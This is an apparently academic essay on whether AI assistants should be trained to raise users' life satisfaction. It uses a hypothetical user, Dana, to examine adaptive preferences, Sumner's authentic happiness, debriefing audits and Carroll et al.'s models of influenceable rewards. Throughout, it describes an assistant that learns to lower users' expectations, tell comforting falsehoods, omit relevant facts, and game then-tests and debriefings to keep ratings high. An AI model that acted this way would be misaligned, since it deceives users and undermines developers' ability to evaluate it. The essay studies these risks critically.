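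The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in 2009 that dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as mere adaptation begs the question. Their satisfaction looks like a symptom of adaptation only to someone who already believes that disability makes life worse, so the adaptation can't be evidence for that belief. The reasoning she rejects would also let a prejudiced majority dismiss the happiness of gay people.

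Barnes's objection puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overrule a satisfied person's judgment about their own life. That burden can be met for hunger, since we have independent reasons to think that hunger is bad for people. Dana's case is less clear, because some people live well with one close friend and a lot of books.

Serene Khader, who writes about development work with women, has tried to identify harmful adaptive preferences without treating people as unable to think for themselves. In her 2011 account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that hinder flourishing, and we have reason to believe the person would change it after reflection and in better conditions.

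A mother who eats too little so that her sons can eat may fit this description, or she may have made a hard choice because food was scarce. If she ate properly once there was enough for everyone, there would be nothing wrong with her values. Khader wants development workers to find this out by talking to her, rather than assume that she undervalues her own health.

Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that if these preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. Two women might be equally content with husbands who belittle them, though one used to want better treatment and gave up, while the other never wanted it. If the first woman is badly off, the second surely is too, even though her preference never adapted to anything, so the problem seems to be the marriage.

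This seems right about how well the two women are doing, but how a preference formed can still affect whether a person is running her own life. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he argues that covert influence undermines it. He calls an influence covert if it could no longer explain the person's preference once she knew about it. For example, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if he knows that he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

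Colburn's definition improves on Elster's, which relies mostly on the process being unconscious. That criterion is too broad, because people seldom decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks wanting food or sleep threatens their autonomy.

### Response shift and the then-test

Health researchers have tried to measure changes in standards directly. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz published an influential model of response shift, in which what a person means by a rating changes in up to three ways. Each could happen to Dana's rating of her job:

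- Recalibration changes her internal standards. She used to call a job with unpaid overtime a 4, and now she calls it a 6.
- Reprioritisation changes her values. Pay now matters less to her than pleasant colleagues.
- Reconceptualisation changes what she takes the question to be about. A good job used to mean interesting work, and now it means work that she can forget about at six o'clock.

The then-test is designed to detect recalibration. Suppose Dana rates her job 4 in January. She discusses it with the assistant for three months, nothing about the job changes, and in April she rates it 6. A researcher then asks her to look back and rate the job as it was in January, using the standards she has now. If she answers 6, the calculation is

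recalibration = retrospective rating − January rating = 6 − 4 = 2

adjusted change = April rating − retrospective rating = 6 − 6 = 0

The test correctly shows that the whole rise came from a change in her standards. It can also show improvements that ordinary scores miss. If therapy taught someone to expect more, they might rate their life 5 both before and after therapy, but look back and rate their earlier life 3. The adjusted change would be +2.

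The method's main weakness is that it depends on memory. People often infer what they used to be like from how much they assume they have changed. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross found that students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, although the course hadn't improved their grades. If Dana feels that three months of conversation must have done some good, she might look back and rate her January job a 4. The adjusted change would then be +2, with no sign of recalibration.

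The calculation also becomes hard to interpret if her values have changed, because she is rating both jobs by what she cares about in April. In formal models of changing preferences, using her current values is one of several possible choices. Even a perfect then-test would show only that her standards had moved, not whether they had been too high before.

A further problem with using the adjusted change as a reward is that the assistant could increase it by making January look worse. It would only have to say, "You were in such a bad place when we first talked," and Dana might find that flattering.

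A developer could ask a user to rate the same written description of a stranger's job in January and again in April. If her rating rose, her standards had probably fallen. But this test would miss an assistant that had persuaded her to expect less only for herself.

### An outside party that gains

Suppose Dana's manager has twice promoted someone else and still expects her to work late. The assistant could help her apply for other jobs, or it could encourage her to see work as something that pays for the weekend. If she has no better prospects, the second course is sensible, and Bruckner's defence applies. But she may have prospects she hasn't looked into.

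The assistant also partly shapes what Dana believes about her opportunities. Elster suggests that people may adapt to the opportunities they perceive, which can be fewer than they have. If the assistant often mentioned how many applicants each vacancy attracts, Dana would lower her hopes by herself, without the assistant having to argue against ambition or tell her anything false.

Lower expectations can do more damage in a relationship. If Dana is upset whenever her boyfriend takes an hour to answer a message, expecting less would probably be good for both of them. If he humiliates her in front of his friends, and the assistant keeps reminding her that every couple has problems, expecting less could keep her in the relationship. Her satisfaction might rise by the same amount in either case. Khader's questions help distinguish the two cases, since humiliation threatens her basic flourishing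 and a slow reply doesn't. It would also help to know whether Dana would stay if she had somewhere else to live.

Ordinary adaptation need not benefit anyone else. Elster treats the deliberate manipulation of people's wants as a separate matter and condemns it for violating their autonomy. He also doubts that rulers make their subjects content with little. Contented subjects are convenient for rulers, but he thinks the subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable. He agrees with the historian Paul Veyne that rulers who set out to produce such contentment would fail.

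An assistant can learn to lower Dana's expectations without intending to, because training favours whatever raises ratings. If lowering her expectations raises ratings, that helps to explain why she hears such replies. Elster found no such link between the benefit to the rulers and the reason people adapted.

If Dana stops looking for friends and spends the evening talking to the assistant, the developer gets a better score and perhaps more use of its product. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw on a distinction between nudges, which make it easier for people to do what is good for them, and "sludge", which serves whoever uses it to influence them. They also point out that behaviour often comes before preference. If Dana stays in for enough evenings, she may come to prefer it, even if the assistant never recommends it.

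If someone else gains from a person's contentment, that is a reason for suspicion but not proof that anything is wrong. Employers have always benefited from staff who expect little, and therapists earn money from clients who feel better. A therapist who teaches someone to accept a chronic illness may be doing what the client needs. The assistant is different because it can adapt its advice to one person's worries while training reinforces whatever worked on thousands of others. The experiments on persuasion suggest that passing remarks have little effect, but nobody has yet trained an assistant on life satisfaction and measured whether its users' standards change.

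Colburn's account suggests checking whether the advice would still persuade Dana if she knew why she was getting it. She might learn that the assistant often recommends modest expectations because users who adopt them give higher ratings, and still decide that the advice is sound. If it stopped persuading her, the influence was probably covert. Colburn allows that someone could openly choose to have an expert change her preferences by hidden means, so Dana could ask the assistant to help her care less about promotion on those terms. But if the assistant gave her advice she hadn't asked for, she would have to rely on the developer for an honest explanation, because a trained model usually has no record of which ratings made a reply more common.

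## Authentic satisfaction as a test

Suppose someone does explain honestly to Dana how her assistant came to recommend modest expectations and what it left out, then asks whether she is still satisfied with her life. If she says no, we might conclude that her earlier satisfaction was worth little. The philosopher L. W. Sumner's theory of wellbeing supports this conclusion. In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (1996), he identified wellbeing with authentic happiness, meaning happiness that is both informed and autonomous. By happiness he meant that a person endorses the conditions of her life, or experiences them as satisfying or fulfilling.

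### Informed and autonomous

Sumner explained why he added the conditions in an earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992). He agreed with hedonists that nothing can make a life go better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, at least indirectly. But if you found out that your friends' affection was a deception, you would probably be hurt and angry, which suggests that you cared about their real feelings and not just how they seemed to feel. People don't always care whether an experience is real, though, and Sumner thought it "excessively puritanical" to insist that an evening of illusion is always worse for us than an evening of real life.

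Sumner therefore let each person decide how much the truth matters. He rejected a stricter condition that would count satisfaction only if it rested on justified beliefs. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010) quotes a passage objecting that this condition would dictate to people how much their ignorance should matter to them, when "that is for them to decide". Missing information makes satisfaction inauthentic only if it concerns a part of life that clearly matters to the person and would change how she judges her life. It makes no difference if Dana is wrong about when the walking group was founded, but it probably does if she is wrong about whether its members like her.

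Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, first states the condition more strictly, requiring that the person have no false beliefs about things that matter to them. The two versions differ when someone is wrong about something important but wouldn't be bothered by the truth. Sumner's treatment of a deceived businessman fits the looser version. The man's wife is unfaithful, his partner is embezzling, and his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car. If he found out, he might call his life a farce, or he might say it was great anyway. Sumner thinks neither answer would be a mistake.

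The autonomy condition is for people who may know the facts but have adapted to hardship. Sumner suspects that their standards have been "artificially lowered or distorted by processes of indoctrination or exploitation". His objection is that they never had the chance to form their own values, not that the values they hold are wrong. As Petersen points out, Sumner gives no full account of autonomy. In practice, he would take people at their word unless there was evidence that they were misinformed or that their standards weren't their own.

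### Debriefing Dana

Sumner's theory suggests a test for contentment that an assistant has brought about:

1. Ask the user to rate her life.
2. Tell her the facts that bear on the parts of her life she cares about, including any the assistant got wrong or left out.
3. Tell her how the assistant influenced her judgement, and what its developer rewarded it for.
4. Ask her to rate the same period again.

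The third step goes beyond Sumner's information condition, which concerns the circumstances of a person's life. It serves autonomy, because Dana can hardly judge whether her standards are her own without knowing where they came from. The question in the last step is about the period before the debriefing, because bad news can upset anyone, and Dana might feel awful on hearing the truth and still think that the spring went well.

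The first case is a false statement. Dana worries that Priya, from the walking group, is avoiding her. The assistant says that Priya is abroad until the end of the month. It has no grounds for this, and Priya is at home. Dana stops worrying and rates her life 6 instead of 5. If she would go back to 5 on learning the truth, the extra point isn't authentic. But she might say that she never much cared where Priya was and just needed someone to stop her brooding. Then the extra point would be authentic, so the test doesn't rule out every comforting falsehood.

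The test is harder to apply when the assistant tells only selective truths. Suppose it often tells Dana, truthfully, that plenty of adults have only one or two close friends and that living alone has its pleasures. It never mentions that in the newsletter she forwarded, two other newcomers to the walking group ask for company. After three months she wants fewer friends, and her rating has risen by two points. If reading the newsletter properly would have changed her mind, her satisfaction fails the information condition.

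If the assistant withheld only its reason for choosing those remarks, the case depends on autonomy, and choosing which truths to tell isn't obviously indoctrination. But the influence was covert, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people can't consent to covert influence and may fail to resist it. Debriefing Dana applies Colburn's check. If she goes back to wanting more friends, her contentment depended on her not knowing. If she doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because she may be judging the explanation by the standards the assistant gave her.

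In the third case, the assistant keeps reminding Dana that since the move she has found a flat, kept her job and learned to get home without a map. She discovers that it says these things because users who hear them give higher ratings. She laughs and says that it's all true and that she had been too hard on herself. Her circumstances haven't changed, but on Sumner's theory she is better off, provided that her endorsement is autonomous.

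Sumner's theory limits the fourth premise of the argument against wellbeing rewards, that a rise due only to changed feelings or standards isn't fully an improvement. The theory supports that premise for contentment that wouldn't survive a debriefing, but contradicts it for contentment that would. Similarly, the philosopher Dan Haybron suggests in *Happiness*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that antidepressants may make happiness more authentic if depression was preventing someone from being himself. Many people worry that the drugs make it less authentic.

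The debriefing would also have to cover what Dana missed. She might be glad of ten comforting conversations when she compares them with nothing, but regret them when she learns that similar users who got practical help had made friends by the summer. A developer could tell her this reliably only if it had randomly assigned some users to practical help.

### Whether the endorsement is her own

If Dana endorses her contentment, we can ask whether her endorsement is autonomous. If she defends that endorsement, we can ask the same about her defence, and so on without end.

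Sumner takes people at their word, which stops this regress in ordinary life, where nobody has a particular reason to doubt them. This works less well for Dana, who has talked every day to a system that was rewarded for raising her opinion of her life. Those conversations are some evidence that her standards aren't entirely her own.

Dana's deeper values may be harder to shift. Ashton and Franklin point out that a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. An assistant that made Dana content with a quiet weekend may therefore have left her views on what sort of person she wants to be unchanged, and she could use those views to judge its influence. But Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easily a system could change these deeper values.

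*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* argues that people with narrow horizons lack more than information. Part of the problem, on this view, is irreducibly evaluative, so theories that rest on a person's own attitudes can't solve it as they stand. Dana's case shows the difficulty, because her mother also spent years telling her to be grateful for what she had. Someone who calls the assistant's encouragement a distortion but her mother's part of an upbringing has to decide which influences are good for people, and Sumner wanted to leave such decisions to Dana.

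One could instead look at the process, such as whether each assistant gave her a straight answer when she disagreed. That would help with crude cases, but a patient, courteous assistant that was always ready to discuss the other side would pass even if it turned the conversation to gratitude every evening.

### What inauthentic happiness is worth

Petersen asks us to imagine having time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. You dislike the first and would go only to avoid a bad conscience, but he would think you came out of affection and would be very happy. If he knew the truth, he would say that the visit had done him no good. The second knows why you would come and would enjoy the visit a little. If inauthentic happiness has no value, only the second man gains anything from a visit. Sumner also held that wellbeing is all that ultimately matters in ethics, so he seems committed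 to ignoring the first man's happiness, a conclusion Petersen finds hard to believe.

Petersen makes the same point about suffering. In his example, a man holds a gun to your head, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. You would not have been frightened if you had known, so on Sumner's theory, as Petersen reads it, we can't say that those ten seconds were bad for you. Sumner has a partial answer, since he accepts in his 1992 article that physical pain is bad simply because of how it feels. He could extend this to terror, but then it's unclear why the pleasant calm of someone who believes a lie shouldn't also count as good because of how it feels.

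The natural repair is to count inauthentic happiness for less. Petersen notes that Sumner mentions this possibility himself, and objects that the two conditions would then no longer be necessary for wellbeing. That is a real cost to the theory but hardly one to a developer, who could use the conditions as a discount:

value of a rise = part that survives debriefing + k × part that doesn't

The value of k lies between 0, the strict version of Sumner's theory, and 1, at which debriefing makes no difference. Ten comforting conversations raised Dana's immediate rating by 3.0 points, and ten helpful ones raised it by 2.0 on average. Suppose she would stand by only 1.0 of the points from comfort but all of the points from help. Comfort is then worth 1.0 + 2.0k, which is more than help whenever k is above one half. A developer would have to choose k and could not determine the right value from the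 ratings.

### Haybron's doubts about life satisfaction

Haybron questions whether life satisfaction is important enough to play this role. To be satisfied, a person has to think her life is good enough, and her values may not determine how good it must be. Given everything Dana cares about, she could reasonably be satisfied with a 2 out of 10 or only with a 9. She also cares about many things that have no common scale, so whether she rates the same mixture of good and bad a 4 or a 7 may be arbitrary.

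People can therefore change their answer without making a mistake or learning anything about their lives. Someone may be very satisfied with their life after a funeral and dissatisfied with it after a school reunion. Haybron imagines a cancer patient who is more satisfied than before his diagnosis, because he now puts more weight on gratitude and fortitude. He may also believe, without contradiction, that he is worse off than he used to be.

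This is a serious problem for the debriefing test. An assistant could teach Dana to be grateful, tell her openly that it was doing so, and raise her rating from 4 to 7. She might know all the relevant facts and stand by the higher rating, yet still say no if asked whether her life was going any better.

A defender of Sumner could reply that he never equated happiness with an answer on a questionnaire. His theory also requires that the person experience her life as fulfilling. Developers could address part of the problem by asking Dana whether the things she cares about, such as friends, work and health, are each going better than in January, instead of asking how satisfied she is. Haybron suggests that adding up particular satisfactions in this way might weaken his objections. A general feeling of gratitude would affect the result less, although someone would still have to decide how much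 each part counts.

In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008), Haybron keeps the idea of authentic happiness but treats happiness as a person's emotional condition and grounds its value in the fulfilment of that person's nature. On this view, Dana's debriefed rating would be only one piece of evidence about how she is doing. If she approved of her life but was constantly anxious, she could still be doing badly.

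### Lives that pass and still lack something

Suppose Dana spends every evening with the assistant, knows everything about how it works, and is happy with the arrangement. She passes the test, but objective-list theorists would say she still lacks friendship, which would be good for her whether or not she misses it.

Sumner argued that a theory of wellbeing must not rank some kinds of life above others, and that a mere list of goods can't be such a theory. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, rejects both claims, though he agrees that many different kinds of life are good for people. Sumner can answer that a life with friends might be more admirable without being better for Dana, because a life can be valuable in ways other than being good for the person living it.

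The two sides disagree only about users who would stay content after a debriefing that covered all the relevant facts. If people who spend every evening with an assistant tend to become miserable after a few years, the debriefing should say so, and many users would presumably change their minds. For those who stay content, objective-list theorists have to explain why the lack of friends is bad for someone who understands it and doesn't mind.

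Critics of Sumner have a better case when a loss never affects a person's experience. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* gives the example of a woman who never learns that someone raped her, and treats it as certain that the rape made her worse off. Sumner can say that her later happiness isn't authentic, since the truth would change how she saw her life. But he also holds that something harms people only if it affects their experience, so he can't easily count the rape itself as a harm if it didn't affect hers.

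### Rewarding the second rating

If a developer uses the debriefed rating as the reward, the reward is still something Dana reports and the assistant can influence. Her immediate rating without a debriefing favours comfort over help, by 3.0 to 2.0, while her debriefed rating favours help, by 2.0 to 1.0. Training on the debriefed rating would therefore favour help. But if the assistant does the debriefing, training will also favour whichever explanation lowers the rating least. Suppose it learns to explain things so gently that comfort keeps 2.2 of its 3.0 points. Comfort would then earn more than help again, and Dana's satisfaction would have passed the test for authenticity.

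Someone else therefore has to inform Dana, and that person needs access to the conversations and to some facts about her life that didn't come from the assistant. This protects only the debriefing itself, because in the weeks beforehand the assistant could tell her, "People may say I was just trying to cheer you up, but you and I know how hard you've worked." If remarks like that helped keep ratings from falling after the debriefing, training would make them more common.

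An independent informant would also struggle to explain how the assistant had influenced a user. Carroll and colleagues note that even designers don't fully understand what their models do, and that asking people whether a system changed them can prompt them to say yes. A comparison group would help with this prompting effect. Suppose debriefing lowers ratings by 1.5 points among the assistant's users, and a similar debriefing lowers them by 0.5 points among users of a bland assistant. The 1.0-point difference is a better estimate of how much users' contentment depended on not knowing how the assistant had influenced them.

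Some people would rather not learn that they have been deceived. Petersen imagines that the deceived businessman doesn't want to know the truth, because it might spoil a life he enjoys, and suggests that fewer of us would then deny that he is doing well. A developer could ask people when they sign up whether they consent to hearing unwelcome facts, but those who agreed might be the least likely to have been believing comforting falsehoods.

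The test seems more useful as an audit. A developer could debrief a small random sample of consenting users and keep their second ratings out of training, so that the model would not be trained to get ratings that hold up after debriefing. If average wellbeing scores rose by a point and half of that gain disappeared after users were debriefed, the developer would know that something was wrong with the reward. Repeatedly releasing whichever model did best in the audit would still select for such ratings to some extent, but choosing among a few finished models is much weaker selection than training on millions of replies.

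Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before the change, which they compare to film classification warning viewers about a film's content before they watch it. This has an advantage over debriefing people afterwards, because in January Dana would answer by standards that the assistant hadn't yet had much chance to change. She might refuse then and, if the advice went ahead anyway, be sincerely glad of it in April.

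## Which version of the person should judge

If Dana refuses advice in January and is glad of it in April, a developer who trains on her ratings has to decide which answer counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice mathematically. It begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

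Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. A survey at that point would record a success, although the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

### A person whose judgement can change

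Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. The version that Carroll and colleagues propose, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of mental states the person might be in. A mental state θ includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a turns world state s and mental state θ into s′ and θ′, so an action can change the person as well as the world. In Dana's case, θ would include both her mood and her standards.

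Each reward function can evaluate any moment, including moments when the person is in a different mental state. Dana in January can therefore have a view about a future in which she has happily given up on making friends. A process is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy, meaning no rule for choosing actions, is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. In symbols, no single policy π maximises

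E_π[ Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

for every θ in Θ.

In their simplest example, an AI at each step either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores the conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at +10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores them at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer always wants to see them. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

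### How the time horizon affects influence

Suppose the developer adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Over H steps, the totals are

always show conspiracy theories = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

always do nothing = 10 × H

If the AI shows them, it loses 100 points once because Bob objects, then gains 100 points at every later step because he approves. After two steps it has 0 points, compared with 20 if it had done nothing. After three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and after ten they are 800 and 100.

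Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite, deterministic processes with two mental states, where a particular action changes the person for good. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average score per step under policy π, starting from world state s and mental state θ. Theorem 1 states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_changed) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_original) > ε

then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the total score will change the person. Here s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the change, ε is a positive number, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never make the change. The proof rests on the fact that reaching the change takes a fixed number of steps and so has a limited cost, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing by more than ε per step on average.

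The theorem applies to good influence as well as bad. If practical help made Dana more confident and she gave higher ratings from then on, that would count as changing her. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find.

Shorter horizons don't reliably prevent influence. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system with a short horizon scores well by showing clickbait, which people enjoy once before losing trust in the recommendations. Over a longer horizon, that loss of trust lowers its scores, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. In a further example, influence benefits the system only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps. For Dana, a longer horizon would discourage flattery that she soon sees through, but it would give the assistant time to benefit from a slow change in her standards.

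A developer may also be using a longer horizon than they realise. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that recommends one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If the developer keeps retraining it on the resulting sessions and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans whole sessions. A reward model that predicts Dana's answer to a survey two weeks later could have the same effect if the developer kept refitting it to new conversations.

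### Eight rules for whose score counts

The paper compares eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation they use. To see how they would treat a life-satisfaction score, suppose Dana's assistant can do one of three things each month. Hopeful Dana wants a circle of friends, and resigned Dana has stopped wanting one. The two would score each kind of month out of 10 as follows.

| What the assistant does that month | Hopeful Dana | Resigned Dana |
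|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 |
| Helps her look for friends | 6 | 4 |
| Encourages her to expect less | 1 | 8 |

Dana starts out hopeful. A month of encouragement to expect less makes her resigned from the next month on. The other two options don't change her. Over six months, the eight objectives give these results.

| Objective | Whose score counts | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Dana as she is each month | Encourages her to expect less (41 points, against 36 for help) |
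| Final | Dana as she is at the end, for all six months | Encourages her to expect less (48, against 36) |
| Initial | Dana as she was at the start | Helps |
| Natural-shift | Dana as she would have been each month without the assistant | Helps |
| Constrained | Dana as she is each month, but the assistant may not alter how her judgement develops | Helps, if making friends doesn't change her |
| Myopic | Dana as she is now, for this month only | Helps |
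| Privileged | Whichever Dana the developer considers the right judge | Depends on the choice |
| Pareto with unambiguous desirability | Every possible Dana, each of whom must do at least as well as with no assistant | Nothing |

A developer who added up a person's monthly survey scores would be using the real-time objective. Hedonists have the best reason to accept this objective, since they hold that what matters is how each month feels to the person living through it. But adding the scores makes sense only if a 6 means the same in March as in January, and an assistant could exploit any change in what the scores mean.

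Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person normally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, the person scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction, but over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An assistant could likewise earn more reward by making Dana a more generous rater, even if every version of her wished it wouldn't.

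A defender of real-time scores might say that Bob would have scored conspiracy theories lower than −100 if they were really so bad for him. A low enough score would block the influence by outweighing everything the believer would add later. But the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The final objective resembles a survey in June that asks Dana to look back over the half-year. People often understand their choices better in hindsight, but here the 8 from resigned Dana also replaces the 1 that hopeful Dana gave the first month. Influence therefore scores higher even over a single month, by 8 to 6. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF roughly similar to this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

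The initial objective protects whichever judgement Dana held when she signed up, whether hopeful or resigned. If she had signed up already resigned after a bad year, the assistant would discourage her for six months and continue even if she began to hope again. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Asking her again every few months might not help, since resigned Dana could repeat that she wants to stay as she is.

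An assistant that judges by someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant persuades him to become one. He hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

The natural-shift objective lets Dana's judgement develop only as it would have without the assistant. Suppose loneliness would otherwise have made her resigned by April. The assistant would then help her for three months and spend the next three encouraging her to expect less, even if the help had worked and she was still hopeful.

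A myopic assistant has no reason to make Dana resigned, since it ignores later months. But if she became resigned for some other reason, it would keep her that way, because she would give her highest scores to the months in which she stayed resigned. It would also choose clickbait, or flattery that pleases her today but disappoints her next month.

The constrained objective allows help in this example only because making friends leaves Dana's judgement unchanged. Real friends would affect her moods, her beliefs and what she wants, as would most conversations that are useful, so the constraint would forbid them all. In most of the paper's examples, it permits only inaction.

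Under the Pareto objective, every version of the person must score a policy at least as high as having no assistant. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better for one version without being worse for another. Over six months, resigned Dana scores help at 24 points and doing nothing at 36. Hopeful Dana scores encouragement to expect less at 6 and doing nothing at 24. No mix of the two passes either, because the help needed to make up hopeful Dana's loss lowers resigned Dana's score by more than the encouragement raised it.

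The Pareto objective does better when the versions partly agree. Taylor, another of the paper's examples, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both think staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

With the privileged objective, the developer chooses which version of the person should judge. One candidate is a version of Dana who knows the facts and how the assistant has influenced her, as in the debriefing based on Sumner's theory. But developers would have to decide what makes a judge ideal. Franklin and colleagues point out that people disagree about this too, since some feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection.

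A developer could also combine the two Danas' scores. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew recommends a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. In this example, the assistant should help if hopeful Dana's scores get more than half the weight, encourage Dana to expect less if they get under 40%, and do nothing in between. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to set such weights, and warn that revising them at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

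### Corruption and growth with the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Exercise gives her energy, and when she is energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even when judging what the trainer should do while she is tired.

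Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. If they are right about both, any objective that uses only the numbers must get one of the cases wrong, because it gives the same answer for both.

The same is true of Dana's table. Suppose "hopeful" Dana is in fact envious and measures herself against her old school friends, while "resigned" Dana has stopped comparing. The assistant can help her keep up with them or encourage her to care less about keeping up. All eight results stay the same, but encouraging her to care less now looks right.

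One could object that the model is incomplete, because whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's belongs in the description of the state or in the scores. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on such gaps, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information. The objection seems right about particular facts. For example, a developer could record whether the assistant had told Dana anything false. But someone would still have to decide how much each fact matters, and that can't be determined from the ratings.

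The examples are also very simple, and they assume that the developer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. A real developer would know much less, and would still have to choose which version of the person should judge, with harder calculations to do. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

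### Later work

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the cost of tying people to their past values. In their model, society keeps changing, and a person's values do best when they keep up. An assistant learns those values gradually and pulls the person back towards what it has learned. If society changes at a steady speed v, the person's values end up behind by

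lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and w is how fast the person learns from society. With the default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind society, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. The person may also keep using the assistant, because people in the model stop when it no longer matches their values, not when they and the assistant have both fallen behind.

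This supports the worry about lock-in, but the model assumes that keeping up with society is good for people. In the model, the assistant also pulls people only towards their own past, not towards whatever would raise its reward. Faster updating reduces the lag, but for Dana it would mean judging by her latest standards, which the assistant may have just lowered.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses which answers to use when people's moral judgements shift over time. It suggests weighting answers differently when people have changed their minds for legitimate reasons, such as further deliberation, and using noise-tolerant methods when the variation is random. An assistant trained on Dana's ratings could change her judgements in ways that are neither random nor the result of deliberation, so a developer would still need to find out what changed her mind.

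The most direct reply to Carroll comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that the Pareto objective would often recommend inaction, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people anyway. They would keep the person's wellbeing as the target but add five constraints. The assistant shouldn't

- cause too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values
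- leave the person regretting how things went
- change the person's preferences too much or too fast
- increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences
- close off the person's options while it is unsure what they want.

The first two would do little to protect Dana. Once she is resigned, she may feel less conflict about a quiet Saturday, and she wouldn't regret how things went, because the test uses her judgement at the end. The limit on factual errors would catch a misleading picture of how many friends other people have. Keeping her options open would count against discouraging her from the walking group.

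To limit how much the assistant changes her preferences, a developer would compare them with how they would have developed under some baseline policy, add up the differences over time and cap the total:

Σ d(preferences with the assistant, preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

The formula measures how far Dana has moved, but not whether the move was good for her. A large B would let the assistant slowly lower her standards, while a small B would prevent it from helping her become much more confident. Kanwal and Tran don't specify B or the baseline. They suggest comparing an educational assistant with a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone already becoming addicted.

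## Whether there is a sharp line

Searching for the right judge or baseline assumes that making Dana content is different from improving her life. There are good arguments against that assumption, including one that is more than two thousand years old.

### Feelings are part of a life

One argument is that relieving distress is itself a way of improving a life, because how a life feels to the person living it is part of how good it is. If Dana spent March in dread and April at ease, April was a better month for her, even if she had the same job and knew the same people.

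People who aren't hedonists can agree with most of this. Someone who thinks friendship and knowledge are good for people can also think that dread is bad for them. A critic of wellbeing rewards should therefore grant that a better mood is usually a real gain.

The best reply is that a gain in one part of a life can cause a larger loss in another, because feelings also guide what people do. A person with appendicitis who takes enough painkillers is more comfortable but in more danger. Anderson and colleagues point out that a woman in labour may be in severe pain but extremely happy, while someone who scrolls and snacks all evening may enjoy it but know that it isn't good for them. They also cite research suggesting that people get used to short-term gains, and that feeding an addictive habit may make it feel less rewarding over time. To know whether relief improved Dana's life as a whole,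 we would have to know what it replaced and how long it lasted.

### Changing one's judgements

Stoic and Buddhist teachers held that the right remedy for distress is often to change how one sees things. Epictetus wrote in *The Handbook* that people are disturbed not by things "but by the views which they take of things". He advises a bereaved parent to say that the child has been "restored", not lost, and says it is better to die of hunger without grief or fear than to live in plenty and be troubled. If he is right, an assistant that changed Dana's outlook but not her circumstances might have given her what she most needed.

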